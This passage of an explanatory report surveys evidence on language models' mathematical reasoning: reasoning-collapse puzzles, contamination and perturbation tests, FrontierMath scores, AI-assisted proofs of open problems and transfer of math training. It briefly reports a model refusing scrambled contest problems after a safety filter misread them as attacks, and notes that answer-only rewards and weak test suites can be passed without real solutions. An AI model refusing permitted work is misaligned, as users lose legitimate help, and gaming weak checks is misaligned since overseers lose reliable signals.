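| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is equally good at every move.

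*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude, was the most widely read reply. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had received zeros on unsolvable puzzles. The reply also argued that the models had run out of room to list the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, the models could write it.

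Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Its two main points explain only some of the failures. Claude had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in just 11 moves. The models' output limit was 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, the solution for ten disks needs only about 10,000. The limit would make a full list impossible only from 13 disks on, where the list would need about 82,000 tokens.

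*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025), a retest later that summer, let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the output limit no longer mattered. The models still struggled at about eight disks, but they solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published by Meyerson and colleagues in November 2025, describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Each call gave a fairly small OpenAI model the strategy and the current position and asked for only the next move. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and it discarded answers that were badly formatted or far too long.

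It is surprising how few votes this takes. If a model is right with probability p, independently each time, and its wrong answers all agree (the worst case), then the chance that the wrong move gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, this is about one in a million, so the system would complete all the moves about 34% of the time. At k = 4, it is about one in 100 million, and the system would succeed 99% of the time while sampling each move only about four times. With one attempt per move, it would have practically no chance. The method requires a task that somebody can split into small steps in advance, and it fails if the model is wrong more often than right at any step. The result shows that a long chain of exact steps is possible with a model that makes occasional errors, but not that the model could have found the strategy.

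### Did the limits mean there was room for better architectures?

In 2022, some people argued on internet forums that these limits were a reason to expect rapid progress. A transformer does a bounded amount of sequential work per token and has no memory between tokens apart from the text and what it can recompute from it. The forum posters also believed that it provably can't divide large numbers in a single step. Yet transformers were already writing working programs, and Minerva had just solved half of the MATH problems. The posters reasoned that if a network with these limits could do that much, then much of what we call intelligence must be computationally simple, and a network without the limits should do far better. They saw chain-of-thought prompting as a first step toward removing the limits, and thought that further breakthroughs might not be necessary.

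Critics replied that competition problems need only a small body of knowledge and short, well-known procedures that appear many times in the training text. They added that even a bad chess program can beat most people, because most people haven't studied chess. They also thought the models' trouble with simple arithmetic showed how hard it is to make an architecture even slightly better. Defenders of the argument answered that the MATH benchmark is difficult for most people too, and that few had expected a score of 50% so soon.

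The claim about division was too strong, since circuits of fixed depth can divide. But the forecast that more sequential work would bring large gains was right. Reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering, soon did much better than their predecessors. The critics' explanation fits Minerva fairly well, since Minerva relied heavily on memorised formulas, but it doesn't fit the open problems that models solved in 2026, for which nobody knew a procedure.

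The gains came without replacing the transformer. DeepSeek-R1 is one, and it does extra sequential work by writing more tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that a better architecture might be hard to find because of what they call the parallelism tradeoff. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the hardware processes all the positions at once, but any network that is equally easy to run in parallel will probably have similar limits. Mamba, a well-known alternative, also falls within TC⁰ under the standard assumptions. Written steps largely avoid the tradeoff during pretraining, because the model can learn in parallel from all the steps already in the training text. It has to work through steps one by one only when it solves a new problem.

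## Could the results come from memorised problems?

Memorised problems explain part of the scores of small and older models on public mathematics tests, but not the best results since 2025. By then models were doing well on contest problems that nobody outside the contest had seen, and in 2026 they solved problems that had no known solution. It is harder to rule out the weaker claim that models depend on familiar methods and do badly when a problem only looks familiar.

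### What memorisation predicts

GSM8K and MATH have been online with their solutions since 2021, so test problems can easily end up in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model could get a problem right by reproducing a memorised solution, and its score would then be a poor guide to how it does on new problems.

A model that has memorised only answers should fail when the numbers in a problem change. A model that has memorised methods should have little trouble with new numbers, but should fail when a small change to the problem makes the old method wrong. Neither kind of memory is enough to solve a problem that nobody has solved before.

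The size of a drop in score on new problems matters as much as whether there is one. Suppose a model has memorised a quarter of a test and can solve 70% of the other problems. It scores 25% + 0.75 × 70% = 77.5% on the test and 70% on new problems of the same difficulty. A model that could only recite memorised answers would score almost zero on the new problems.

### Models that can finish the question

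Minerva's developers found few signs of memorised solutions in 2022, but some later models had clearly been trained on test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of them. Given the first 80%, it answered 63.8% of the questions correctly, even though the end of a problem usually states what to find.

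Contamination may also explain why training with random rewards improved this model but mostly failed to improve other model families. The training might just have made this model more likely to produce solutions it had already memorised.

Models outside the Qwen family also show signs of contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B. The baseline model, Pythia-1.4B, scored about 14.8%, so part of each figure is probably noise. On GSM8K, a minimal change of wording reduced the signal to zero for all four models, which is good evidence that they had stored the original text. It doesn't show how they solve the problems, because a model can have memorised a question and still have to work out the answer.

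### New grade-school problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on scores directly in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and kept the new set, called GSM1k, private.

This comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, and the team checked this in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models whose training text predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

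Some newer models, especially those in Microsoft's Phi family and those from the French company Mistral, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop.

Even the contaminated models could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop, and it seems unlikely that the company removed test problems from only that model's training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test problems.

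### Changed names, numbers and clauses

The best-known argument that models only match patterns came from Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Changing only the names made little difference on average, but changing the numbers lowered most scores.

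They also made the problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. The second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

A further version adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

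| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models were probably incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated the reasoning steps in their training data. Some columns of the table support this conclusion much more strongly than others.

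Changing the names and numbers is the fairest test of memorisation, because the problem otherwise stays the same, and it lowers scores only slightly. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models. Because fifty versions of one question are not independent, they used a statistical model that allows each template its own difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. The sample of a hundred original problems is also small, so a model that gets 87 of them right could easily have got 84 or 90 on another hundred like them.

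Długosz and colleagues found that the altered problems contain somewhat larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had tried to keep the ranges close. Adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. In five of the eight affected models, the drop was also no longer significant when the worked examples in the prompt used a different wording or format. Some of these small models struggled with arithmetic and some with tracking what each number referred to, so one explanation probably doesn't fit them all.

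The added clauses make a problem harder for anyone, so a lower score isn't by itself evidence of memorisation. The Apple team replies that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps rises. In Gemma2-9b-it, the first added clause multiplies the score by 0.86 and the second by 0.61, whereas equally risky steps would give the same factor twice. But the second clause in the phone problem requires the solver to finish calculating the bill, compare it with $10 and then change it, which is more than one extra step of the same kind. And o1-preview did about as well with two extra clauses as with none, which is hard to explain if it was reciting memorised solutions.

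The irrelevant clause caused the largest drops, even in o1-preview. This may be partly because school problems rarely include details that don't matter, so a reader has some reason to use them. Still, the kiwi question isn't very ambiguous, and these models did convert sentences into operations without checking whether the operations made sense.

Newer models mostly don't collapse when a problem includes distracting context. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changes the 100 source problems Apple used in several ways and at different strengths. Distracting context still made GPT-4o-mini collapse, but not o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025. The prompts differed from Apple's, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

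Even an altered benchmark can end up in a model's training data once it is public. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic, in which letting the model write and run code made it no more robust than written reasoning alone. But GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training-data cutoff, so the model may have been trained on the altered problems.

### When the old method stops working

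Changing only the numbers in a problem can't reveal whether a model has memorised the method for solving it. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students therefore edited 279 problems from MATH's hardest level, making two versions of each. The simple version can still be solved with the original method, while the hard version looks almost the same but needs a different one.

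In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third, so the second person must be in the middle. There are 10 × 2 = 20 such choices out of 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it applied the condition that the three sit together but ignored the order and answered 1/12.

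| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B is an example of heavy memorisation. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. After a simple change to the problems, it solved about 7% of both groups. By contrast, o1-mini's score did not fall after a simple change.

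The hard changes lowered every model's score. It is difficult to say how much of the drop came from memorisation, because the editors deliberately made the problems require more skill, and nobody measured how much worse people do on them. Huang, Guo and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems it could solve in an easier form, and attributed 40% of these errors to memorised methods. At least a fifth of all the problems were ones o1-mini solved in an easier form but not in the hard one, so memorised methods might have lowered its score by about 8 points, roughly half of its drop. With only 20 errors sampled, the true share of such errors due to memorised methods could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two thirds.

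This is the best evidence in the debate that models depend on familiar methods, and it comes from reasoning models that scored over 90% on the original problems. But the evidence is old, since those models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Unlikely answers and scrambled questions

A model that hasn't memorised a particular problem might still favour whatever is common in its training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, looked for this in tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability shouldn't matter.

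One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% of messages right when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time otherwise. In mathematics, GPT-4 did well at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at a similar formula that has no everyday use.

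The same researchers repeated some of these tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Reasoning training had closed most of the gap between common and rare tasks. The model was right 99.9% of the time when asked to form acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first, though it used many more tokens. The bias towards likely answers remained. Accuracy on the cipher fell from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely.

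The most recent test of this kind, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), distorts the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, mixing in the words of a second problem, or winding the text up and down the columns of a grid. The models were told the rule each time, so a patient person could recover the original by hand. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that a safety filter misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

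The usual wording of a problem, then, hardly matters for the strongest models. But a model that has unscrambled an old AIME problem could still have memorised its answer, so this test can't rule out memorisation, while a test on new problems can.

### Contests nobody had seen

Results on new contest problems changed greatly within a year and a half. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluates 11 of the best reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and finds "substantial limitations" in their ability to write rigorous ones. The same generation of models was doing very well on the AIME, which asks only for whole-number answers.

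Training is a likelier explanation for that gap than memorisation, because the 2025 AIME was also a new exam. Rewarding the right final number encourages a model to find that number, and the reward is the same whether the model guesses, relies on an unproved pattern or gives a complete argument.

Four months later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs good enough for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Vatter points out in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that their results looked like those of human contestants. Both systems missed only the very hard sixth problem, as did the 46 students with whom they tied for 27th place. In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% at that year's olympiad. According to NDTV, only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

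Olympiad problems are secret until the contest, so a model trained before then can't have memorised their solutions. It may have memorised the solutions to thousands of earlier contest problems, but training for olympiads largely means learning the methods in those solutions, for students as well as models.

### FrontierMath

Models now score close to the maximum on FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly unpublished. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two are public samples, and Epoch tested models on the other 48.

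| Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that the 31% was 15 of the 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before. Mathematicians who read the solutions mostly approved of them, although some found the explanations imprecise. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the last figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Fable 5 and Astra scores are on a revised version of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable with the early scores. henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra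 also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so Anthropic's score of 88% is more reliable evidence than OpenAI's scores. A rise from 13% to 88% across two rival companies' models is very hard to explain by leaked answers.

Epoch has announced a successor with no answers to leak. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean within a fixed budget.

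### Problems with no solution to remember

An open problem is the strongest test for memorisation, if it really is open. An obscure problem may have a forgotten solution in an old paper, and a model trained on that paper could appear to discover the solution itself. This is very unlikely for a famous problem, because specialists have been searching the literature for decades.

In 1946, Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. In a square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. A grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this: for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large. By August 2026, a language model had found a counterexample (Gowers, 2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). The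 existing literature contained the question and Erdős's grid, but no arrangement good enough to refute the conjecture.

Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, was writing a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first example of a non-sofic group. A group describes a set of symmetries algebraically, and it is non-sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can't approximate it. Another solution concerned giving every pair of people at a party one of k colours. OpenAI's model proved that the number of guests needed to guarantee three people whose pairs all share a colour grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

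The largest batch came two months later, on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch, which reported these figures, said OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So people chose the problems but mostly didn't steer the solutions. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians.

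The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is less clear. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and produced a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model.

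If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the main idea and the agents carried it out. Even then, the agents had no finished proof to reproduce. But the usual tests for contamination look for published problems and solutions, so they can miss an idea that reached a company in some other way.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the clearest case against memorised solutions, because there was no finished proof to draw on. The proof could still draw on all the tools that number theorists had built for the problem over more than 160 years. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof took 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Five days after the announcement, a version of 76,000 lines existed.

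Companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of famous results overstates how often models succeed. Mathematicians' own papers are a useful check. In an analysis of new preprints listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Mathematicians credited AI with a substantial part of the research in 6% of the August preprints.

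### Is it only recombination?

Even when recitation is ruled out, sceptics can still say that models recombine known methods. This is probably a fair description of most of the results, because models learn mathematics from existing writing and proofs consist largely of known lemmas and standard techniques.

The fact that a model's proof recombines known results is a weak reason to play it down, because most published human proofs do the same and finding the right combination is most of the work. Suppose a proof applies ten known results in sequence, and the field offers a thousand to choose from at each step. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and a model that tried a billion every second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. To succeed in days, it has to judge which steps are promising, and that judgement is a large part of what people mean by mathematical ability.

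The description would be stronger if it ruled out something that models can't do. The obvious candidate is inventing a new concept that other mathematicians adopt. In October 2025, before any of the results above, Epoch assessed Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and found it useful for research but limited in creativity. It will become clearer whether the 2026 proofs contain new concepts as mathematicians work through them. That takes far longer than checking that the proofs are correct, because a computer can certify 17 million lines in a day without showing anyone which of them matter.

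### Counterexamples and proofs

In August, Gowers considered a more specific limit, noting that models had used counterexamples rather than proofs to settle nearly all the most famous problems they had solved by then. They did this for the non-sofic group, the colouring problem, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question about polynomials. He added that models could also prove difficult statements.

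This distinction is hard to draw precisely. A counterexample normally refutes a claim of the form "every object of this type has this property". In 1937 the Russian mathematician Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a threshold N beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the claim that every N fails as such a threshold, but nobody would call it a counterexample, because finding N was not the hard part. Gowers argues that what matters is which object the solver has to look for.

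By this standard, the results of November 2026 were mixed. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every number in a certain infinite set lies on one line, so to settle it Claude and Alpöge had to prove something about all of those numbers rather than find a special object. On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an outside force. That proof depends on constructing one badly behaved flow, so it fits the August pattern.

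One proof of this size shows that models aren't limited to finding counterexamples, but it doesn't show that they are equally good at proofs and counterexamples. The August pattern may also be due as much to mathematicians as to models. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture spend most of their effort trying to prove it, so false conjectures may have been the easiest famous problems left.

### Strong on hard problems, weak on easy ones

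Gowers argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would have produced a flood of results. October's 722 manuscripts look rather like such a flood, but the model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it was given, and nobody has a good rule for predicting which ones.

Human ratings of difficulty are a limited guide to which problems a language model will solve. In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) collected 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, along with the contestants' scores. Those scores tracked experts' difficulty ratings closely, with a correlation of magnitude 0.80, but the accuracy of six language models stayed about the same across the three levels of difficulty. The models were small or old, and all the problems were near the top of the difficulty scale,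 so the finding may not hold for current systems. On wider collections of contest problems, the models were less accurate on harder problems.

Vatter, a mathematics professor, asked GPT-5-Instant, the fast version of OpenAI's 2025 model, to prove that among any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1, two have no common factor. He sets this problem for first-year students. The model paired off the numbers as {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, which leaves 2n + 1 on its own. Its proofs then either omitted the leftover number or relied on the false claim that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one (9 and 6 share the factor 3). He never saw it finish the proof in dozens of attempts.

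The same model gave a sound outline of the proof that half of all primes have the form x² + 3y², a proof that takes years of university study to follow. A student who could do that would not make the model's mistake on the first-year problem. The slower "thinking" version solved that problem, but only after writing a similar faulty proof, finding the flaw, failing to repair it and starting again.

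Simple memorisation doesn't explain these failures well. The first-year problem had been on a public forum for over a decade, with a correct answer posted eight minutes after the question, so a model that worked by recall should have got it right. The failures suggest weak checking, since each answer contained the main idea but ended with a false step that the model didn't correct.

Daniel Litt, whose bet against AI research papers came up earlier, expects such unevenness to last. Epoch AI titled its January 2026 interview with him "AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time". Ten months later a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is consistent with his view, because a model with uneven abilities can be very good at some tasks, and Lean can reject false steps. Where nothing checks the argument, a mistake like the one about odd and even numbers can still get through.

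## Does skill in mathematics carry over to other kinds of reasoning?

Training a language model on mathematics often makes it better at programming and at other problems with exact answers. In experiments with small models, the gains in law, medicine and finance have been close to zero, and some models got worse at things they could do before. The strongest models now do well in theoretical physics too, at least on questions with checkable answers.

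### Two views of what mathematics trains

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks mathematics trains a general ability. A proof can take days of consistent reasoning, and a single mistake can ruin it, so a model that writes long proofs has to find and fix its own errors. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Bubeck compares this to school, where students learn mathematics because it forces them to think logically, rather than to prepare them for writing proofs. He expects progress in other sciences to follow, since OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to mathematics.

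Others think that AI has improved fastest wherever a computer can check the answers, and that mathematics is the best example. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of ability, but it warned that those three consist largely of mathematics and programming. The astrophysicist Adam Frank goes further in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026). He compares mathematics to chess because both have formal rules that a machine can apply step by step, whereas the other sciences depend on experiments and on objects, such as planets and societies, that nobody could derive from axioms.

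If Bubeck is right, training a model only on mathematics should also make it better at other subjects. If checking is what matters, most of the gain should stay close to the subject it was trained on. We can't tell which is true from the leading models, because companies train them on many subjects at once. A model that is good at both algebra and contract law may be good at both only because it was trained on both. A fair test would compare models that differ only in the subjects they were trained on.

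### Why it matters that a computer can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and even an academic experiment involves many attempts. One such experiment, described in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ran for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. A program can compare that many final answers with an answer key with very little computation, but a person who took five minutes over each attempt would need about 68 years of full-time work.

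Mathematics answers can also be graded with little dispute. *BV-Blend* (2026) gives this as a reason for using mathematics in training experiments, since grading requires neither subjective ratings nor a trained judge with exploitable biases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists other subjects that allow automatic checks. A program can run tests on code, look up a fact in a database or determine who won a game. These checks aren't perfect, because code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong.

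Condolence letters and career advice have no answer key. Developers usually train a reward model instead, a second model that learns from human preferences to score whole responses. It can grade millions of responses with little human effort, but its scores only estimate what people would prefer.

Answers are harder to check in science than in mathematics. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected training problems in six subjects. They kept 54,400 of about 162,000 mathematics problems, but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. Fixed rules couldn't grade many of the science answers, so the team used a small language model to grade them and filtered the questions more strictly because its grades were less reliable.

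Some questions, such as whether a cancer drug works, have a clear answer that takes years to find. Frank's point about experiments applies here, because developers can't hold up a training run for 1.6 million clinical trials.

### Models that practised only mathematics

The best-known controlled experiment is by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not made similar gains in other subjects. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer.

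| Average score | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The published average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is 60.0%, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

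Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both worked for mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning more than halved the average score on the easier tasks. On a test of following precise instructions, the fine-tuned copy fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the reinforcement-learning copy scored 70.0%. Huan and colleagues also asked for a resignation email. Supervised fine-tuning had changed the ranking of 158 tokens in the reply, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. The 158 included "Alternatively" and six copies of "Wait", so the fine-tuned model was apparently writing the email the way it would work through a competition problem.

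Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to about 65% or more with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The model seems unlikely to have learned that much about planning from algebra. It may have been giving its answers in the wrong form before the training. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised the average by 9.5 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by only 0.9.

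Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained both the Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on almost the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning made both better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics, perhaps because the solutions it imitated came from a Qwen model. So reinforcement learning does have an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, but the gains it produces in mathematics don't always carry over to other tasks.

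### When a useful habit becomes a bad one

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results by separating the choice of a method from the work of carrying it out. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning makes a language model keep the methods that were most useful in training and drop the rest. Among the methods it keeps, the old preferences stay in proportion. If the model always carries out a suitable method correctly, its chance of success on a new problem is

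P(success after training) = P(kept and suitable) / P(kept)

where both probabilities on the right are from before training. Suppose that on some new problem a model chooses algebra 40% of the time, working through cases 20% of the time and trial and error 40% of the time. Training on mathematics then removes trial and error. If only algebra works on the new problem, the chance of success rises from 40% to 0.40/0.60, or 67%. If only trial and error works, it falls from 40% to zero.

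Real training is less drastic. When the team compared 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method absent from the original model's 16 attempts. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) makes a similar distinction, finding that practice on artificial tasks improved models' general approach to mathematics problems, but that accurate calculation still required practice on mathematics itself.

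### Little gain in law, medicine and finance

Transfer is weakest in subjects that depend on specialist knowledge. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects the models had practised and fell by an average of 3.2 points in the others. Changes in the other subjects ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, but 12 of the 18 models got worse.

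Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 points on a mixture of medical, legal, financial and fact-checking questions. Hu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, so the result again depended on the starting model.

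This isn't very surprising for law or medicine. Answering a legal question often depends on knowing the rule, which training on algebra doesn't teach. Small models also probably know less than large ones, so these results may understate how much a model that already knows the law could benefit from better reasoning.

Training on harder mathematics problems can make transfer worse. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either a full range of mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems scored higher on the AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on the programming test HumanEval (73.1% versus 82.3%).

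### Other subjects help mathematics too

The evidence suggests that training on other subjects helps mathematics more than training on mathematics helps them, the opposite of what we would expect if mathematics were an especially good way to learn reasoning. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from one subject. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

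| Practised on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on knights and knaves puzzles improved mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics did. Of the four subjects, mathematics helped science the least. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included so much mathematics that almost any practice would bring out the model's mathematical ability. Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in larger models. Mathematics, programming and science improved with practice on almost anything, while logic, tables and predicting what a program will do mostly needed practice on the same kind of task.

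The nine-point gain in science probably doesn't mean the model got better at science. The test, GPQA, gives four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The model scored 10.7% before it practised mathematics and 19.6% afterwards, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model on a selection of GPQA questions with a different setup, and it scored 43.4% both before and after practising mathematics.

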